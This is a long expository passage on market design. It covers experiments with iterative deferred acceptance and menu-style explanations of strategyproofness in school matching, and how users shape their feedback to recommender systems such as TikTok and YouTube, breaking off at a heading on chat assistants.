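A district that can't use an OSP rule can still run DA in rounds instead of collecting ranked lists. In each round, every student without a place picks one school. The schools keep or reject applicants as they do in ordinary DA, and rejected students pick again in the next round from the schools that haven't rejected them. Students can't switch while a school is keeping them. Economists call this iterative, sequential or dynamic DA.

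In Ana, Ben and Cy's district, honest play would go like this:

| Round | Picks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana and Ben pick X, Cy picks Y | X keeps Ben and rejects Ana, Y keeps Cy |
| 2 | Ana picks Y | Y keeps Ana and rejects Cy |
| 3 | Cy picks X | X keeps Cy and rejects Ben |
| 4 | Ben picks Z | Z keeps Ben, and the process ends |

Everyone gets the same school as they would with honest lists, without submitting one. Honesty here means that each student picks their favourite among the schools that remain. The district can also publish every school's cutoff after each round. Ben would then know in round 4 that he has no chance at Y, which is keeping Ana, and that only Z is open to him.

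### Experiments with rounds

Bó and Hakimov (2020), in *Iterative Versus Standard Deferred Acceptance*, tested this on 288 students in Berlin. Groups of eight competed for eight universities with one seat each. Some universities admitted by maths grade, some by language grade and some by the average of the two. Participants knew everybody's preferences but only their own grades. They earned 22 euros for a seat at their favourite university and 3 euros less for each step down their ranking. Each group went through 20 markets under one of three rules, with new preferences and grades in each market.

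| | Lists | Rounds, no cutoffs | Rounds with cutoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest play, markets 1–10 | 41% | 54% | 59% |
| Honest play, markets 11–20 | 55% | 74% | 82% |
| Stable matches, all markets | 37% | 60% | 65% |
| Total earnings, relative to honest play by everyone | 97.8% | 99.4% | 99.1% |

Rounds still produced more honest play than lists when Bó and Hakimov ignored everything on a list below the university the student got. Without that adjustment, the comparison looks unfair to lists, because a list had to have all eight universities in the right order, while in rounds only the picks people made could count against them.

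Playing in rounds made the matches fairer, since many more of them were stable, but it hardly raised the students' total earnings. When a student's misreport lets someone with a lower grade take a seat she would have preferred, she loses, but the other student usually gains.

Klijn, Pais and Vorsatz (2019) found a smaller effect in *Static versus dynamic deferred acceptance in school choice*. Students followed their true preferences only slightly more often when they chose in rounds than when they submitted a ranked list. Hermstrüwer (2019), in *Transparency and Fairness in School Choice Mechanisms*, says rounds also had a slight advantage in stability, but Bó and Hakimov point out that this advantage was not statistically significant.

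Bó and Hakimov suggest two reasons why their own effect was larger. Klijn and his co-authors used four schools instead of eight, which leaves less room for mistakes on a list, and they told participants everything about each other's preferences and priorities. The number of schools seems the more likely reason, because Bó and Hakimov had also found more stable matches in rounds in an earlier set of sessions with complete information. (They replaced those sessions because the results for individual behaviour weren't robust.)

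Playing in rounds doesn't guarantee good results. Hermstrüwer describes an experiment by Echenique, Wilson and Yariv in which both sides of the market made decisions and DA ran step by step. Participants still skipped partners they wanted, and fewer than half of the markets ended in a stable match.

### A weaker guarantee

These improvements are surprising because choosing in rounds weakens the incentive to be honest. If Ana submits a list, she sets her second choice before she learns anything about Ben. In rounds, she can react to what he does, and he may be able to exploit that.

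Suppose all three students like X best, and Ana and Ben both like Z second. Cy has the highest priority at X, and Ana outranks Ben at Z. But Ana would rather take an empty school than push somebody out. If Ben is honest, X rejects him and Ana in round 1. Both then pick Z, which accepts Ana, and Ben ends up at Y, his last choice. If Ben picks Z in round 1 instead, Ana learns from the cutoffs that somebody has it and picks Y, so Ben keeps Z. If the students submitted ranked lists instead, Ben would get Y either way, because Ana's list would send her to Z whether or not Ben had a place there.

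Honesty is therefore not a dominant strategy in rounds. Hiding the cutoffs doesn't restore it, as Bó and Hakimov show with an example in which one student's next pick depends on how early a university rejected her. Honesty is still an equilibrium, because if everybody else always picks their favourite remaining university, a student can't improve her chances by doing otherwise. Bó and Hakimov had predicted on theoretical grounds that lists would produce more honesty than rounds, but the results contradicted this.

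### Why might rounds help?

A student has fewer cases to imagine when she chooses in rounds. To fill in the third line of a list, she has to imagine that two schools have rejected her, whereas in rounds she makes a third pick only if they have. Bó and Hakimov found that most of the difference in mistakes between the two formats was in the first one or two choices. If having fewer cases to imagine were the main benefit, the difference would be in later choices. The first pick may be hard in either format, because the student still has to see that trying for her favourite won't hurt her chances elsewhere.

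She also has less to rank. Eight universities can be listed in 40,320 orders, and Bó and Hakimov note that with 1,000 universities, a full list would be almost impossible to write, while picking one at a time would be manageable. Laboratory participants don't benefit much from this, because they can read the ranking off the payment table. Real applicants might benefit more, especially if they can put off researching a school until they need to, much as German applicants do when early offers arrive.

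The third explanation, which Bó and Hakimov favour, is feedback. In all three versions of their experiment, the typical mistake was to skip a popular university, or one where the student's grade was low, and try for a safer one. A student who does this expects to get in. When she applies in rounds, she learns at once if the safer university rejects her, and a second rejection may convince her that her plan isn't working. When she submits a list, she sees only her final place and has to work out what went wrong.

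The data fit this account, though they don't prove it. Among people who began a market by skipping universities and later went back to them, those who went back earlier were more likely to play honestly in the next market. Lists written in the same pattern didn't predict later honesty. Having made more decisions didn't predict it either, although that test used at most 60 people at a time. Rejections weren't randomly assigned, so the people who went back may already have been closer to understanding the rule.

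If feedback is what matters, splitting a form into several pages won't help. Bó and Hakimov conjecture that asking for a first choice, then a second and so on, without telling people whether each choice is possible, would do no better than asking for the whole list at once. This fits the evidence from clock auctions, where people bid better when they saw rivals drop out.

However, some students get no feedback. A student who skips her favourite and gets into a safer university is never rejected, and she can't switch while that university is holding a place for her. Among students who got the university they had wrongly listed or applied to first, only about a quarter played honestly in the next market, whether they submitted lists or applied in rounds without cutoffs.

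After a first rejection, nearly everyone who could see the cutoffs picked the best university still open to them. This raised honest play in the last ten markets from 74% to 82%, but didn't significantly increase the number of stable matches. Cutoffs could not affect the first pick, where mistakes did the most damage. Among people who played dishonestly in the version with cutoffs, 59% of those who kept the seat they had picked first would have preferred a seat that went to someone with a lower grade, compared with 27% of those who got their seat in a later round.

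### Letting the schools ask

In the last explanation, the loss-aversion model, a student may put a safe school first so that she doesn't get her hopes up for a better one and end up disappointed. Applying in rounds doesn't solve this, because she still has to apply to the better school and wait for an answer. It may even make things worse for someone who dreads rejection, since each ambitious application can now bring an explicit refusal.

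If the schools make the offers instead, a student only has to keep the best one so far. Suppose school B, worth 5 to her, makes her an offer, and school A, worth 10, may make one later. She accepts B for now and switches if A makes an offer. She may still hope for A, but she doesn't have to ask for it, so she can't lower her hopes by not asking.

*Deferred Acceptance with News Utility*, by Dreyfuss, Glicksohn and colleagues, compared four versions of DA, including step-by-step offers. Each of the 500 participants played ten simulated assignment problems. A standard model predicts the same behaviour in every version, but honest play varied between them in the direction that loss aversion predicts. In the experiment by Klijn and co-authors, the step-by-step version in which schools made the offers performed best overall.

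This is weak evidence that disappointment is the reason, because a student with an actual offer also doesn't have to imagine what might happen. A drawback of letting schools make the offers is that, as in the old medical match, the procedure isn't strategyproof for students. A student who receives offers in rounds may gain by turning one down.

### Picking from a shrinking menu

Bó and Hakimov extended the idea beyond DA in *Pick-an-object Mechanisms* (2020). They start from the strong version of OSP, which leaves a designer with essentially one rule, where people take turns picking from what is left and keep what they pick. Under a pick-an-object rule, picks are instead tentative, as in their test with serial dictatorship, and anyone who loses an object picks again from a smaller menu.

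TTC can work this way. All three students first see X, Y and Z. Ana and Ben pick X, and Cy picks Y. Cy has the highest priority at X and Ana has it at Y, so they trade, and Ana gets X while Cy gets Y. Both are now taken, so Ben's new menu contains only Z.

This isn't OSP, because the worst result of honesty is worse than the best result of deviating. If Ben waits for X, somebody else might take Z and leave him with Y, his last choice, when picking Z immediately might have secured it. To see that honesty is still right, Ben has to realize that whenever waiting loses him both X and Z, he could not have had Z anyway, provided the others don't react to his picks.

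Pick-an-object rules can cover both TTC and DA because participants aren't guaranteed to keep their picks. As Zhang explains, a rule that never forces people to take something worse than nothing has a pick-an-object version with honest picks in equilibrium if and only if it is strategyproof and satisfies monotonic discoverability. Roughly, monotonic discoverability means that the operator can find the right allocation by removing objects from people's menus, based only on their picks so far, without ever putting an object back.

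The table shows the rates of honest play that Zhang reports from Bó and Hakimov's TTC experiments. "Cyclic" priorities contain the kind of conflict that rules out an OSP version.

| | List | Pick-an-object | OSP version |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTC, cyclic priorities | 35% | 55% | none exists |
| TTC, acyclic priorities | 56% | 67% | 77% |

Pick-an-object significantly increased honest play in both cases. Where an OSP version was available, people played it even more honestly but didn't get better objects. The same thing happened with serial dictatorship. In the uniform rationing experiment, people made better choices but didn't reach the right split more often. A district that cares only about good matches may therefore lose little by using pick-an-object rules where no OSP rule exists.

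Rounds have not helped in every experiment, however. In one, where people exchanged objects, a gradual version of TTC did no better than the ordinary version. The Crawler, a gradual OSP rule in which people choose whether to stop or continue, produced significantly better allocations than either.

### What rounds cost

Bó and Hakimov's participants made one decision per market when they submitted lists. They made up to eight when they chose in rounds, and everyone had to wait for everyone else. If each round produces only one rejection, a market with eight students and eight universities can take as many as 50 rounds. Those rounds take minutes in a laboratory, but a school district that gave families two days for each round would need more than three months.

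A district could limit the number of rounds, but then honesty would no longer be safe. In the run at the start of this section, Ben gets Z in round 4. If the district stopped after round 3, he would have no place, because X had just dropped him. He could have secured a place at Z by picking it in round 1. The limit works much like a cap on the length of a list, because he has to guess how many ambitious picks he can make before choosing a safe school.

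Colleges in Germany, Brazil and China already use sequential admissions procedures, so running admissions in rounds is practical. But *The iterative deferred acceptance mechanism* (2022) finds shortcomings in the incentives and outcomes of these procedures and proposes iterative DA as an improvement. Applicants in existing systems therefore don't necessarily have the same incentives as participants in the Berlin experiment.

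Real applicants can also stop responding. The Berlin experiment required participants to pick in every round, so it didn't test what happens when families miss a deadline or give up after a third rejection. A district would have to decide how to handle these families. It could ask for a backup list at the start, but then families would have to rank their options, which the rounds were meant to avoid.

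Publishing cutoffs makes the match easier to check, but it also lets students react to each other, as Ana did when she avoided Z. If a university has only one seat, publishing its cutoff also reveals the exact grade of the student it is keeping.

Rounds also reveal less about what people want. If a student's first pick keeps her until the end, the district learns which school she likes best but not how she ranks the rest. Some families may welcome that, but a planner deciding which schools to expand would have less information than an honest full list would provide.

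## Does explaining the rule, or giving advice, help?

A district that switches to admissions in rounds has to change its whole calendar. Continuing to collect ranked lists and explaining the rule better would be much easier.

Most explanations of DA follow the algorithm step by step. With some effort, Ana can use one to work out who ends up where. But it doesn't do much to show her that an honest list is safe, because the usual proof of that is long and technical.

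Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas (2023), in *Strategyproofness-Exposing Mechanism Descriptions*, suggest explaining a rule to one participant at a time through a "menu description", which has two steps. The first step uses only other people's reports to find her menu, which is the set of outcomes she could still get. The second step gives her the outcome on the menu that she ranked highest. The proof that honesty is her best strategy then takes one sentence: her report can't change what is on her menu, and an honest report gets her the best outcome on it.

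In a second-price auction, a bidder's menu is to win and pay the highest rival bid, or to get nothing and pay nothing. Or suppose three people vote on how warm to keep a room, and the middle vote wins. If the other two vote for 18 and 22 degrees, the third person's menu is every temperature from 18 to 22, and she gets the one closest to her vote. If she wants 24, voting for 24 gets her 22, and exaggerating wouldn't make the room any warmer.

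The economist Peter Hammond proved in 1979 that a rule is strategyproof if and only if everyone always gets her favourite item from her menu. So every strategyproof rule has a menu description, though it may be clumsy. In a school match, for example, one can find a student's menu by running the whole procedure as if she had listed only school X, checking whether she gets in, and then doing the same for every other school.

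Once her menu is fixed, a student is in the same position as someone choosing from what is left in a serial dictatorship. Gonczarowski and colleagues point out that a menu description therefore presents the rule to her as an obviously strategyproof (OSP) choice, even if it is deferred acceptance (DA), which generally has no OSP version.

### Finding Ana's menu

Gonczarowski and colleagues found a shorter way to work out a student's menu under DA. They leave her out and run the procedure with the schools making the offers. She can have any school that ends up with an empty seat or with a student who has lower priority than she does.

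Without Ana, X and Y both make offers to Cy, and Z makes one to Ben. Cy keeps Y, which he prefers, so X makes an offer to Ben, who gives up Z to accept. Z then makes an offer to Cy, who rejects it, so Ben has X, Cy has Y, and Z is empty. Ana has lower priority than Ben at X but higher priority than Cy at Y, so her menu is Y and Z, and her honest list gets her Y.

If Ben ranks Z first, he turns down X, which stays empty. Ana has higher priority than Ben at Z and higher priority than Cy at Y, so all three schools are on her menu. This is the case where she loses by ranking Y first, because she could have had X.

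The schools have to make the offers, because letting the students apply can produce the wrong menu. Suppose we leave Ben out and the other students apply as usual. Ana gets X and Cy gets Y. Ben has priority over Ana at X, so X seems to be on his menu. But if he applied there, Ana would move to Y and displace Cy, who would then apply to X and displace Ben. When the schools make the offers, Cy gets X and Ana gets Y, which correctly leaves only Z on Ben's menu.

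This is harder to follow than the usual description. Ana has to imagine a match with Ben at X and Cy at Y, although in the real one Cy gets X and Ben gets Z. She also has to think about offers from schools, when the form in front of her is for applying to them. And the menus look odd side by side:

| | Menu | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Y, Z | Y |
| Ben | Z | Z |
| Cy | X, Z | X |

School Z has one seat, but it is on every student's menu. A menu description doesn't show why two students never claim the same seat. The usual description makes this clear, because in it each school holds only as many applicants as it has seats.

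The usual description of a rule can sometimes be adapted to show each person her menu. Serial dictatorship needs no change, since each person already picks from what the people ahead of her left. TTC needs only a small change. To explain it to Ana, we first carry out every trade that doesn't involve her, and the schools that remain are her menu. In her district no trade can happen without her, so she can have any of the three schools.

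Gonczarowski and colleagues prove that nothing similar works for DA. With the usual description, the reader goes through each student's list from the top and keeps track of one tentative matching of students to schools. If a description goes through the lists this way and gives both the full result and a student's menu, the reader has to keep track of nearly everything on everybody's list. With 1,000 students and 1,000 schools, that is something like a million entries instead of a thousand. So a district can show families how the seats are filled or why honesty is safe, but it needs two explanations to show both.

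### Testing the descriptions

Gonczarowski and colleagues first tried menu descriptions on two simple rules. In a three-person vote like the one about room temperature, the 100 people who read a menu description voted honestly 80% of the time, compared with 70% for the 100 who read the usual description. Among those who read the menu description, people who understood how the result was calculated were also much more likely to vote honestly. There was no such link among those who read the usual description, so understanding the calculation doesn't seem to have helped them see what to do.

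In a five-person second-price auction, the menu description made no difference. Gonczarowski and colleagues suggest that both descriptions may make it equally apparent that honesty is best. But many people overbid in these auctions, so it may instead be equally hard to see from both.

Gonczarowski, Heffetz, Ishai and Thomas (2024) compared five descriptions of DA, each read by one group of the 542 people who played ten rounds against computers. One group learned almost nothing about the rule. Two groups learned all the steps, one in the usual version and the other in the menu version. A fourth group read a statement modelled on the textbook definition of strategyproofness. The last group read a bare menu description, which leaves out how the menu is worked out. It says only that the participant's own ranking doesn't affect which prizes she can get, and that she will get the one she ranked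 highest among them.

The table shows average scores on the questions about strategyproofness.

| What participants read | Score |
|---|---|
| Almost nothing about the rule | 54% |
| All the steps, in the usual or the menu version | 56% and 58% |
| The textbook definition | 62% |
| The bare menu description | 71% |

After some training on screen, 76% of people given the usual description of DA could work out its result correctly, as could 44% of those given the full menu description. But they learned almost nothing about strategyproofness, since they scored only a few points higher than people who knew next to nothing about the rule. The Colchester parents' good results on a quiz about the procedure are therefore weak evidence that they knew why honesty is best.

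The last two groups both read a statement of strategyproofness before being tested on it, which would be expected to improve their scores. The 9-point gap between them must therefore come from how the idea was explained. To apply the textbook definition, people have to compare their ranking with every other ranking they might have submitted, whatever the other participants do. The menu version instead describes someone choosing from a set.

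The descriptions had much less effect on what people did. Honest play ranged from 48% to 59% across the five groups. People were mostly honest only if they scored above roughly 75% to 80% on the test, and even the best group's average was below that. Better descriptions may therefore have improved many people's understanding of the rule, but not enough to change their lists. Or the high scorers may be people who would have worked it out anyway, in which case raising everyone else's scores would increase honesty less than the threshold suggests.

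People also have to take a bare menu description on trust. The parents in New Orleans who thought a long list would count against their child would read an official assurance that it won't, but would have no way to check it. Gonczarowski and colleagues suggest giving people the full menu description along with a short summary of the part that matters for strategyproofness.

In *Strategy-Proofness Made Simpler*, Katuščák and Kittsteiner (2025) tested a combination of this kind with TTC. Participants read that they would get their favourite among the positions open to them, and that only other people's reports determine which positions those are. The details came from the clumsy method of trying out each position in turn. Gonczarowski and colleagues consider the results promising. People could benefit from help with TTC, since hardly anyone in Guillen and Veszteg's experiment could work through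 an example of it.

### Telling people what to do

An organiser can also skip the explanation and just advise people to be honest. The NRMP told applicants to rank programmes "in order of your true preferences, not how you think you will match". It also used to introduce a video about its algorithm by mentioning that the research behind the algorithm had won a Nobel Prize. The advice is sound, but applicants have to accept it on authority, which can mislead. Google also invoked Nobel Prize-winning theory, for an auction in which honest bidding was a mistake.

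Guillen and Hing (2014), in *Lying through their teeth*, tested how much people rely on such advice. Their participants ranked schools under TTC, some after receiving advice from a third party. More than 70% were honest without advice, but fewer than 30% were honest after wrong advice. Someone who knew why honesty is best under TTC would have ignored the wrong advice, so many of the people who were honest without advice can't have known. This agrees with Guillen and Veszteg, who used reversed rules and found that about half of honest lists come from following a default.

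More surprisingly, correct advice lowered honesty too. People told to report their true preferences did so significantly less often than people given no advice. People given both correct and wrong advice were also less honest than those given none. In Guillen and Hing's 2013 draft, honesty fell much more with mixed advice than with correct advice.

One possible reason is that advice makes people suspect there is a cleverer strategy. A participant who would have copied the order in the payment table might instead wonder why somebody is telling her to, and whether that person wants her to do well. An organiser with a good reputation would arouse less suspicion than a stranger in an experiment.

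Guillen and Hakimov (2018), in *The effectiveness of top-down advice in strategy-proof mechanisms*, studied advice from the organiser. They asked first-year economics students which of three topics they would most like to write an essay on, and most students named the same one. They then used TTC to divide the students equally among the topics, giving different groups different information about the rule. This design avoids the usual problem with field evidence, because the students had revealed their favourites before they had any reason to misreport them. The students also had a strong temptation to misreport, since most of them wanted a topic that only a third could have.

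Gonczarowski and colleagues cite this experiment, and another by Masuda and co-authors, as evidence that telling people that a rule is strategyproof makes misreporting somewhat less common but doesn't eliminate it. So official advice seems to help, and Guillen and Hing's result may apply only to advice from outsiders. The medical students who had taken advice from the NRMP's website were also more honest, but they had chosen to look for it and may already have been more careful people.

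But Gonczarowski and Heffetz review cases in which people became less honest when they learned more about how a rule works. Boston's officials worried about this when they were considering TTC in 2005. According to a presentation that Rees-Jones and Shorrer quote, they feared that families who heard about trading priorities might start listing schools where they had priority, even ones they didn't want, to have something to trade. Similarly, a parent who hears that students displace each other under DA might think she should get her child into a safe school early.

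A district can hardly keep its procedure secret, and families who distrust it will want the details most. But if it puts the details first and the advice to report honestly in small print at the end, some readers will have chosen a strategy before they reach the advice.

### Warnings about a particular list

General advice goes to everyone, including people who don't need it. Software that collects the preference lists can instead check each one for signs of a possible mistake and alert only the person who wrote it.

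On the website for Israel's psychology match, if an applicant ranks a programme without funding but leaves out the same programme with funding, a pop-up points out the omission and asks whether she wants to submit the list anyway. Organisers of the American match for genetic counselling training have since added a similar warning. Rees-Jones and Shorrer like such warnings because they are easy to set up and barely inconvenience applicants who know what they are doing.

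They give no estimate of how many mistakes the pop-up prevents. It doesn't prevent all of them, since dozens of applicants in 2014 and 2015 apparently saw it and went ahead. Perhaps they were sure that they wouldn't get the scholarship, or thought that asking for it would hurt their chances of a place. The question "Are you sure?" doesn't address either belief. It might help more to add that asking for the scholarship can't affect the other choices on the list.

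There is better evidence about a warning sent to applicants in Chile, where Arteaga and co-authors worked on the platform families use to apply to schools. The platform used previous years' data to predict each applicant's risk of ending up without a place. It sent those with a risk above 30% a message with their predicted risk and advice to add more schools. Rees-Jones and Shorrer report that 22% of applicants added schools as a result, and that the risk of getting no place fell by 58%.

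The second figure presumably refers to the people who added schools, because if only 22% of applicants changed their lists, even removing their risk completely would not normally cut the average risk for everyone by more than half. If so, and if those who responded faced about the same risk as the rest, the average risk among everyone who got the message fell by about 13%, which is still a lot for one message. Information about the risk that wasn't personalised was about half as effective. Another study in Chile found that showing college applicants their own chances also made them less likely to end up without a place.

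These applicants had a different problem from the people who misreport in experiments. Their lists may have been in the right order but too short or too ambitious, because they overestimated their chances. The remedy was to add safer schools lower down. Under DA, this can't hurt an applicant who would accept a place at those schools and still has room on her list.

Telling a student about her chances at the schools at the top of her list could have the opposite effect, since she may drop her favourite if she learns she is unlikely to get in. A warning about the risk of getting no place doesn't give her that reason to drop it. It also doesn't depend on her understanding the rule, or on a particular theory of why people misreport. Rees-Jones and Shorrer expect the most effective interventions to be of this sort, because nobody yet knows which theory fits which applicant.

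### Calling a false report a lie

The wording of the form may also affect what people report. Brown and colleagues tested this in 2021 with 159 participants at Texas A&M University, using the game with a principal and two workers.

In each round, two workers each privately know whether they are a beginner or an expert. Both report their type, and the rule uses the reports to assign tasks and salaries. A third player, the staffer, makes no decisions but earns more when the reports are true. An expert clearly does best by telling the truth. A beginner's report doesn't affect her own pay, but if she claims to be an expert, her colleague earns 4 dollars instead of 2 (provided that a colleague who is an expert reports honestly, as nearly all did), and the staffer earns 2 dollars less. Two beginners therefore earn 4 dollars each if both claim to be experts, compared with 2 dollars each if both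 are honest.

One group of workers chose between "Option A" and "Option B". Another had to type "I am a beginner" or "I am an expert", which made deception an explicit lie. The payoffs were identical, but beginners reported truthfully 20% of the time in the first group and 65% in the second. In the second group, the staffer earned 90 cents more per round on average, and the two workers together earned about a dollar less.

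Brown and colleagues also tried changing the incentives. They added a third option, leaving the question blank, so that a false claim was no longer a dominant strategy for a beginner. With neutral labels, this reduced false claims by only 12 points, which could be chance. The comparison is a somewhat weak test of incentives, because a false claim now cost a beginner money only if her colleague left the question blank. Hardly anyone did, so the expected loss was about 5 cents.

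Telling the truth is a dominant strategy for every worker, so this rule is strategyproof by the usual definition. Unlike in DA or a second-price auction, however, a beginner's lie is also a dominant strategy. It never hurts her, and it helps her colleague at the staffer's expense. Under DA, a misreport can lose the applicant a place and may not benefit anyone else. The beginners who switched to the truth needed a reason to give up a profitable arrangement, not help working out what was best for them. Evidently, many people dislike typing a false sentence enough to give it up.

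If a form said that putting a safe school first was a lie, an applicant who thinks she has to do it might still rank schools honestly out of conscience, and under DA she wouldn't get a worse place as a result. But she might also conclude that the district was asking her to sacrifice her interests, and ignore the form. Brown and colleagues' experiment can't show which is more likely. Gonczarowski and colleagues would rather keep morality out of it. They call an honest report "straightforward" because they don't think anyone should regard departures from it as dishonest.

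A ranking is also a vaguer statement than "I am a beginner". Suppose the form warned that ranking anything above your true favourite is a lie. A medical student might think the best training is in Boston but prefer to train in Ohio, where her husband works. The warning might make her feel obliged to put Boston first. In trying to be honest, she would misreport her preferences, and she could end up in the wrong city.

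## Do users shape the feedback they give to recommenders and AI assistants?

Under DA, a published rule makes it safe for students to report their true preferences. Users of TikTok and Spotify have no such protection. These apps run on recommender systems, software that chooses what to show each person next based on what that person and others did before, and the operators describe it only in broad terms. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) quotes TikTok's advice that the best way to shape a feed is to "simply use and enjoy the app". This resembles the NRMP's advice to rank programmes in one's true order, but it comes without proof that acting naturally gets users the best feed they could have. Users also can't check whether the operator follows its rules, because they don't know what the rules are.

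Strategization means changing one's clicks, ratings or other behaviour to influence what an algorithm will show later. This may be quite sensible with a recommender, although it would be pointless under a strategyproof rule.

### Skipping a video one likes

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, give the example of someone who comes across a cat video on Instagram. She would enjoy it, but she thinks that watching it will fill her feed with cats. In their model, a naive user does whatever she enjoys most at the moment, while a strategic user also considers later recommendations. In simplified form, the strategic user chooses the behaviour b that maximizes

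u(z, b) + V(z, b),

where z is the item on her screen, u is how much she enjoys it now, and V is the enjoyment she expects from later recommendations if she responds that way. The naive user maximizes u alone.

Suppose a user is shown a cat video. She values each cat video at 2 and any other video at 3, and she will see ten more videos today. She believes eight of them will be about cats if she watches this one, but only two if she skips it.

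| | Now | Next ten videos | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | 2 | 8 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 22 | 24 |
| Skip | 0 | 2 × 2 + 8 × 3 = 28 | 28 |

She should skip it. But if she will see only three more videos, she should watch it, because the better feed wouldn't last long enough to make up for missing it. Her choice also depends on what she thinks the app records. If she thinks only likes count, she can watch the video without liking it and get 30.

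All of this depends on her beliefs about the algorithm, which may be wrong. But if they are right, the platform may benefit too. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*, a theoretical paper from 2023, gives an example in which a user avoids clicking on comedy videos that she enjoys but that differ from most of what she wants to see. Both she and the platform do better than if she had clicked.

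*Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) predicted that users would mostly pick what they like best, and that any strategic behaviour would be "relatively limited". It acknowledged that people might act differently if they thought a system was pushing content regardless of their interests.

### An experiment with a music player

Cen and colleagues used a music player they had built to test whether users strategize. They recruited 750 people online and analysed the behaviour of 657. Each participant listened to random songs from the charts in two five-minute sessions, and could like, dislike, skip or restart each song.

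The researchers told half the participants that the player was learning their tastes and would recommend music to them at the end. They told the other half that the study was about the tastes of the general population. Before the second session, some participants read that the algorithm would now rely more on likes and dislikes, others read that it would rely more on listening time, and the rest were told neither. The songs remained random in every group, so differences in the music can't explain differences in behaviour.

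In the second session, people who had read about likes rated 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 among people who had read about listening time. Those who received no information rated about 3 fewer than the first group and 3 more than the second. Cen and colleagues had also expected people who read about listening time to listen longer to songs they liked and skip the others sooner, but the evidence for that was weak.

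People who expected recommendations rated 3.6 more songs than those who didn't, skipped 3 more songs within the first five seconds, and spent about a fifth less time on each song. They seem to have given up some enjoyment to show the player more of their tastes.

Cen and colleagues predicted that younger people would strategize more, but found no consistent evidence that they did. Among participants over 35, those who expected recommendations rated 4.4 more songs than those who didn't. Among younger participants, the difference was 2.7 songs, and the gap between the age groups could be due to chance. Younger participants relied more on quick skips. People who often used music apps responded more strongly to the prospect of recommendations than people who rarely used them, perhaps because they value good recommendations more.

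Cen and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that participants were simply trying to please the researchers, for example by pressing the like button because they had read that likes matter. First, people who read about listening time gave fewer likes, although their instructions didn't mention likes. Second, participants changed their behaviour when they were promised recommendations, although no one told them which behaviour mattered.

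Information about the algorithm had about the same effect on participants who expected recommendations as on those who didn't. This fits the strategic account less well, because if people adjust to the algorithm to get better recommendations, the information should matter more to those who expect some. Participants who expected none may have been acting out of habit, as Cen and colleagues suggest, or following a cue. The effect of promising recommendations is therefore better evidence of strategization than the larger gap between 11.7 and 6.4.

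The experiment also can't show that anyone misreported, because the researchers didn't induce preferences and so don't know which songs people actually liked. Someone who rates more songs after learning that ratings count may be giving honest ratings that she would otherwise have skipped.

### Helping the algorithm and hiding from it

A survey after the experiment provides better evidence of misreports. Cen and colleagues asked participants whether they ever try to "talk" to their own algorithms or "hide" things from them, then had ChatGPT sort the answers in ten separate sessions. On average, it classified 47% as clear strategization, 28% as none and 25% as unclear. These figures are rough, since the 47% figure has a standard deviation of 19 percentage points, apparently between sessions. The question also gave examples of strategization, which may have prompted people to say yes.

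Some participants wanted to help the algorithm. One gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated in order to hear more punk, explaining that "sometimes you gotta play along with the algorithm". Others "like" mediocre songs by artists they love so that those artists keep appearing. When one person wants to see ads for a product, they search for it on Google and wait for the ads to appear.

Others try to hide some of their activity from the recommender. They open links in a private browsing window, or keep a separate account for videos that friends send them. One user worries about lending a phone to a friend with different musical tastes. Several dislike being typecast and play music they don't care for to mislead the system. One tries to be "purposefully unpredictable" on YouTube by liking videos at random, then looks through their subscriptions to find what they want.

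Whether these are misreports depends on what a like means. The thumbs-up for Blink-182 was false if it meant "I enjoyed this song" but accurate if it meant "play me more music of this kind". A school district asks for schools in order of preference, so a ranking in any other order is a misreport. A thumb icon can mean either thing, so a user who reads it one way will seem dishonest to an engineer who reads it the other way.

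### Folk theories and the "Not interested" button

Most people have to guess how their feeds work. Researchers call these informal explanations, which people form from experience and hearsay, folk theories. For *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025) interviewed 34 users of Chinese platforms such as Xiaohongshu and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, in 2022 and 2023. One user thought that after a complaint, the platform shows slightly less of the topic to see whether she notices, and that she therefore has to keep complaining.

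Such theories lead people to use ordinary actions as signals. Of the 34 people interviewed, 21 had marked posts as "Not interested", 20 had deliberately ignored or swiped past posts to send the same message, and 19 had searched for something new to change their feed. Twelve had left an app for a while or switched to another, which one of them described as letting the system "cool down". Li and colleagues call actions like swiping and searching "intentional implicit feedback", because engineers usually assume people do these things without meaning to tell the platform anything. The counts cover only what came up in interviews with mostly young people, so they don't measure how common each habit is.

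One user avoided the "Not interested" button because she believed that if many people pressed it, a post might not reach those who needed it. She swiped past instead. Three others turned personalization off, but turned it back on when they found the new feed dull.

Some users doubt that YouTube's "Not interested" button does anything. Liu, Wu and Resnick tested it in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023), using automated accounts that had first watched videos on a particular topic. Pressing the button removed 88% of the unwanted recommendations from the homepage on average, but hardly affected the recommendations that appear while a video is playing. In a survey, 44% of participants didn't know the button existed.

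Kaplan and colleagues ran a newer test on TikTok's mobile app, since earlier audits had mostly studied the website. They copied one account's viewing history to other accounts to see what happened when accounts with the same history behaved differently. In their first test, all the accounts had been watching cooking videos. The table shows what share of the next 200 videos was about cooking.

| What the account did with cooking videos | Share of feed |
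|---|---|
| Kept watching them | 30.5% |
| Skipped them | 16% |
| Watched them, then pressed "Not interested" | 4.75% |

The last figure is roughly what an account with no history would see. The button worked better than skipping in 10 of 15 further runs on cooking, fitness and sports betting, and there was no clear difference in the other 5.

The effect didn't always last. Some accounts showed disinterest in the topic for 200 videos, then went back to watching it. Kaplan and colleagues counted a relapse if such an account then saw significantly more of the topic than a matching account that kept showing disinterest.

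| Topic | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Users sometimes want their feed to relapse. Someone who has rediscovered cooking would want her feed to respond when she starts watching cooking videos again, but someone trying to stop gambling would not want more gambling videos after watching a few, even though the two people's viewing looks the same.

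The TikTok results don't prove the sceptical users wrong. The automated accounts kept signalling disinterest over at least 200 videos, while a real person might press the button twice and give up. The button is also hard to find, since users have to open the "Share" menu or hold a finger on the video. And a feed with half as many cooking videos may still disappoint someone who expected none. The two audits cover different platforms, so they can't show whether these controls have improved since 2023.

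### What people tell chat assistants

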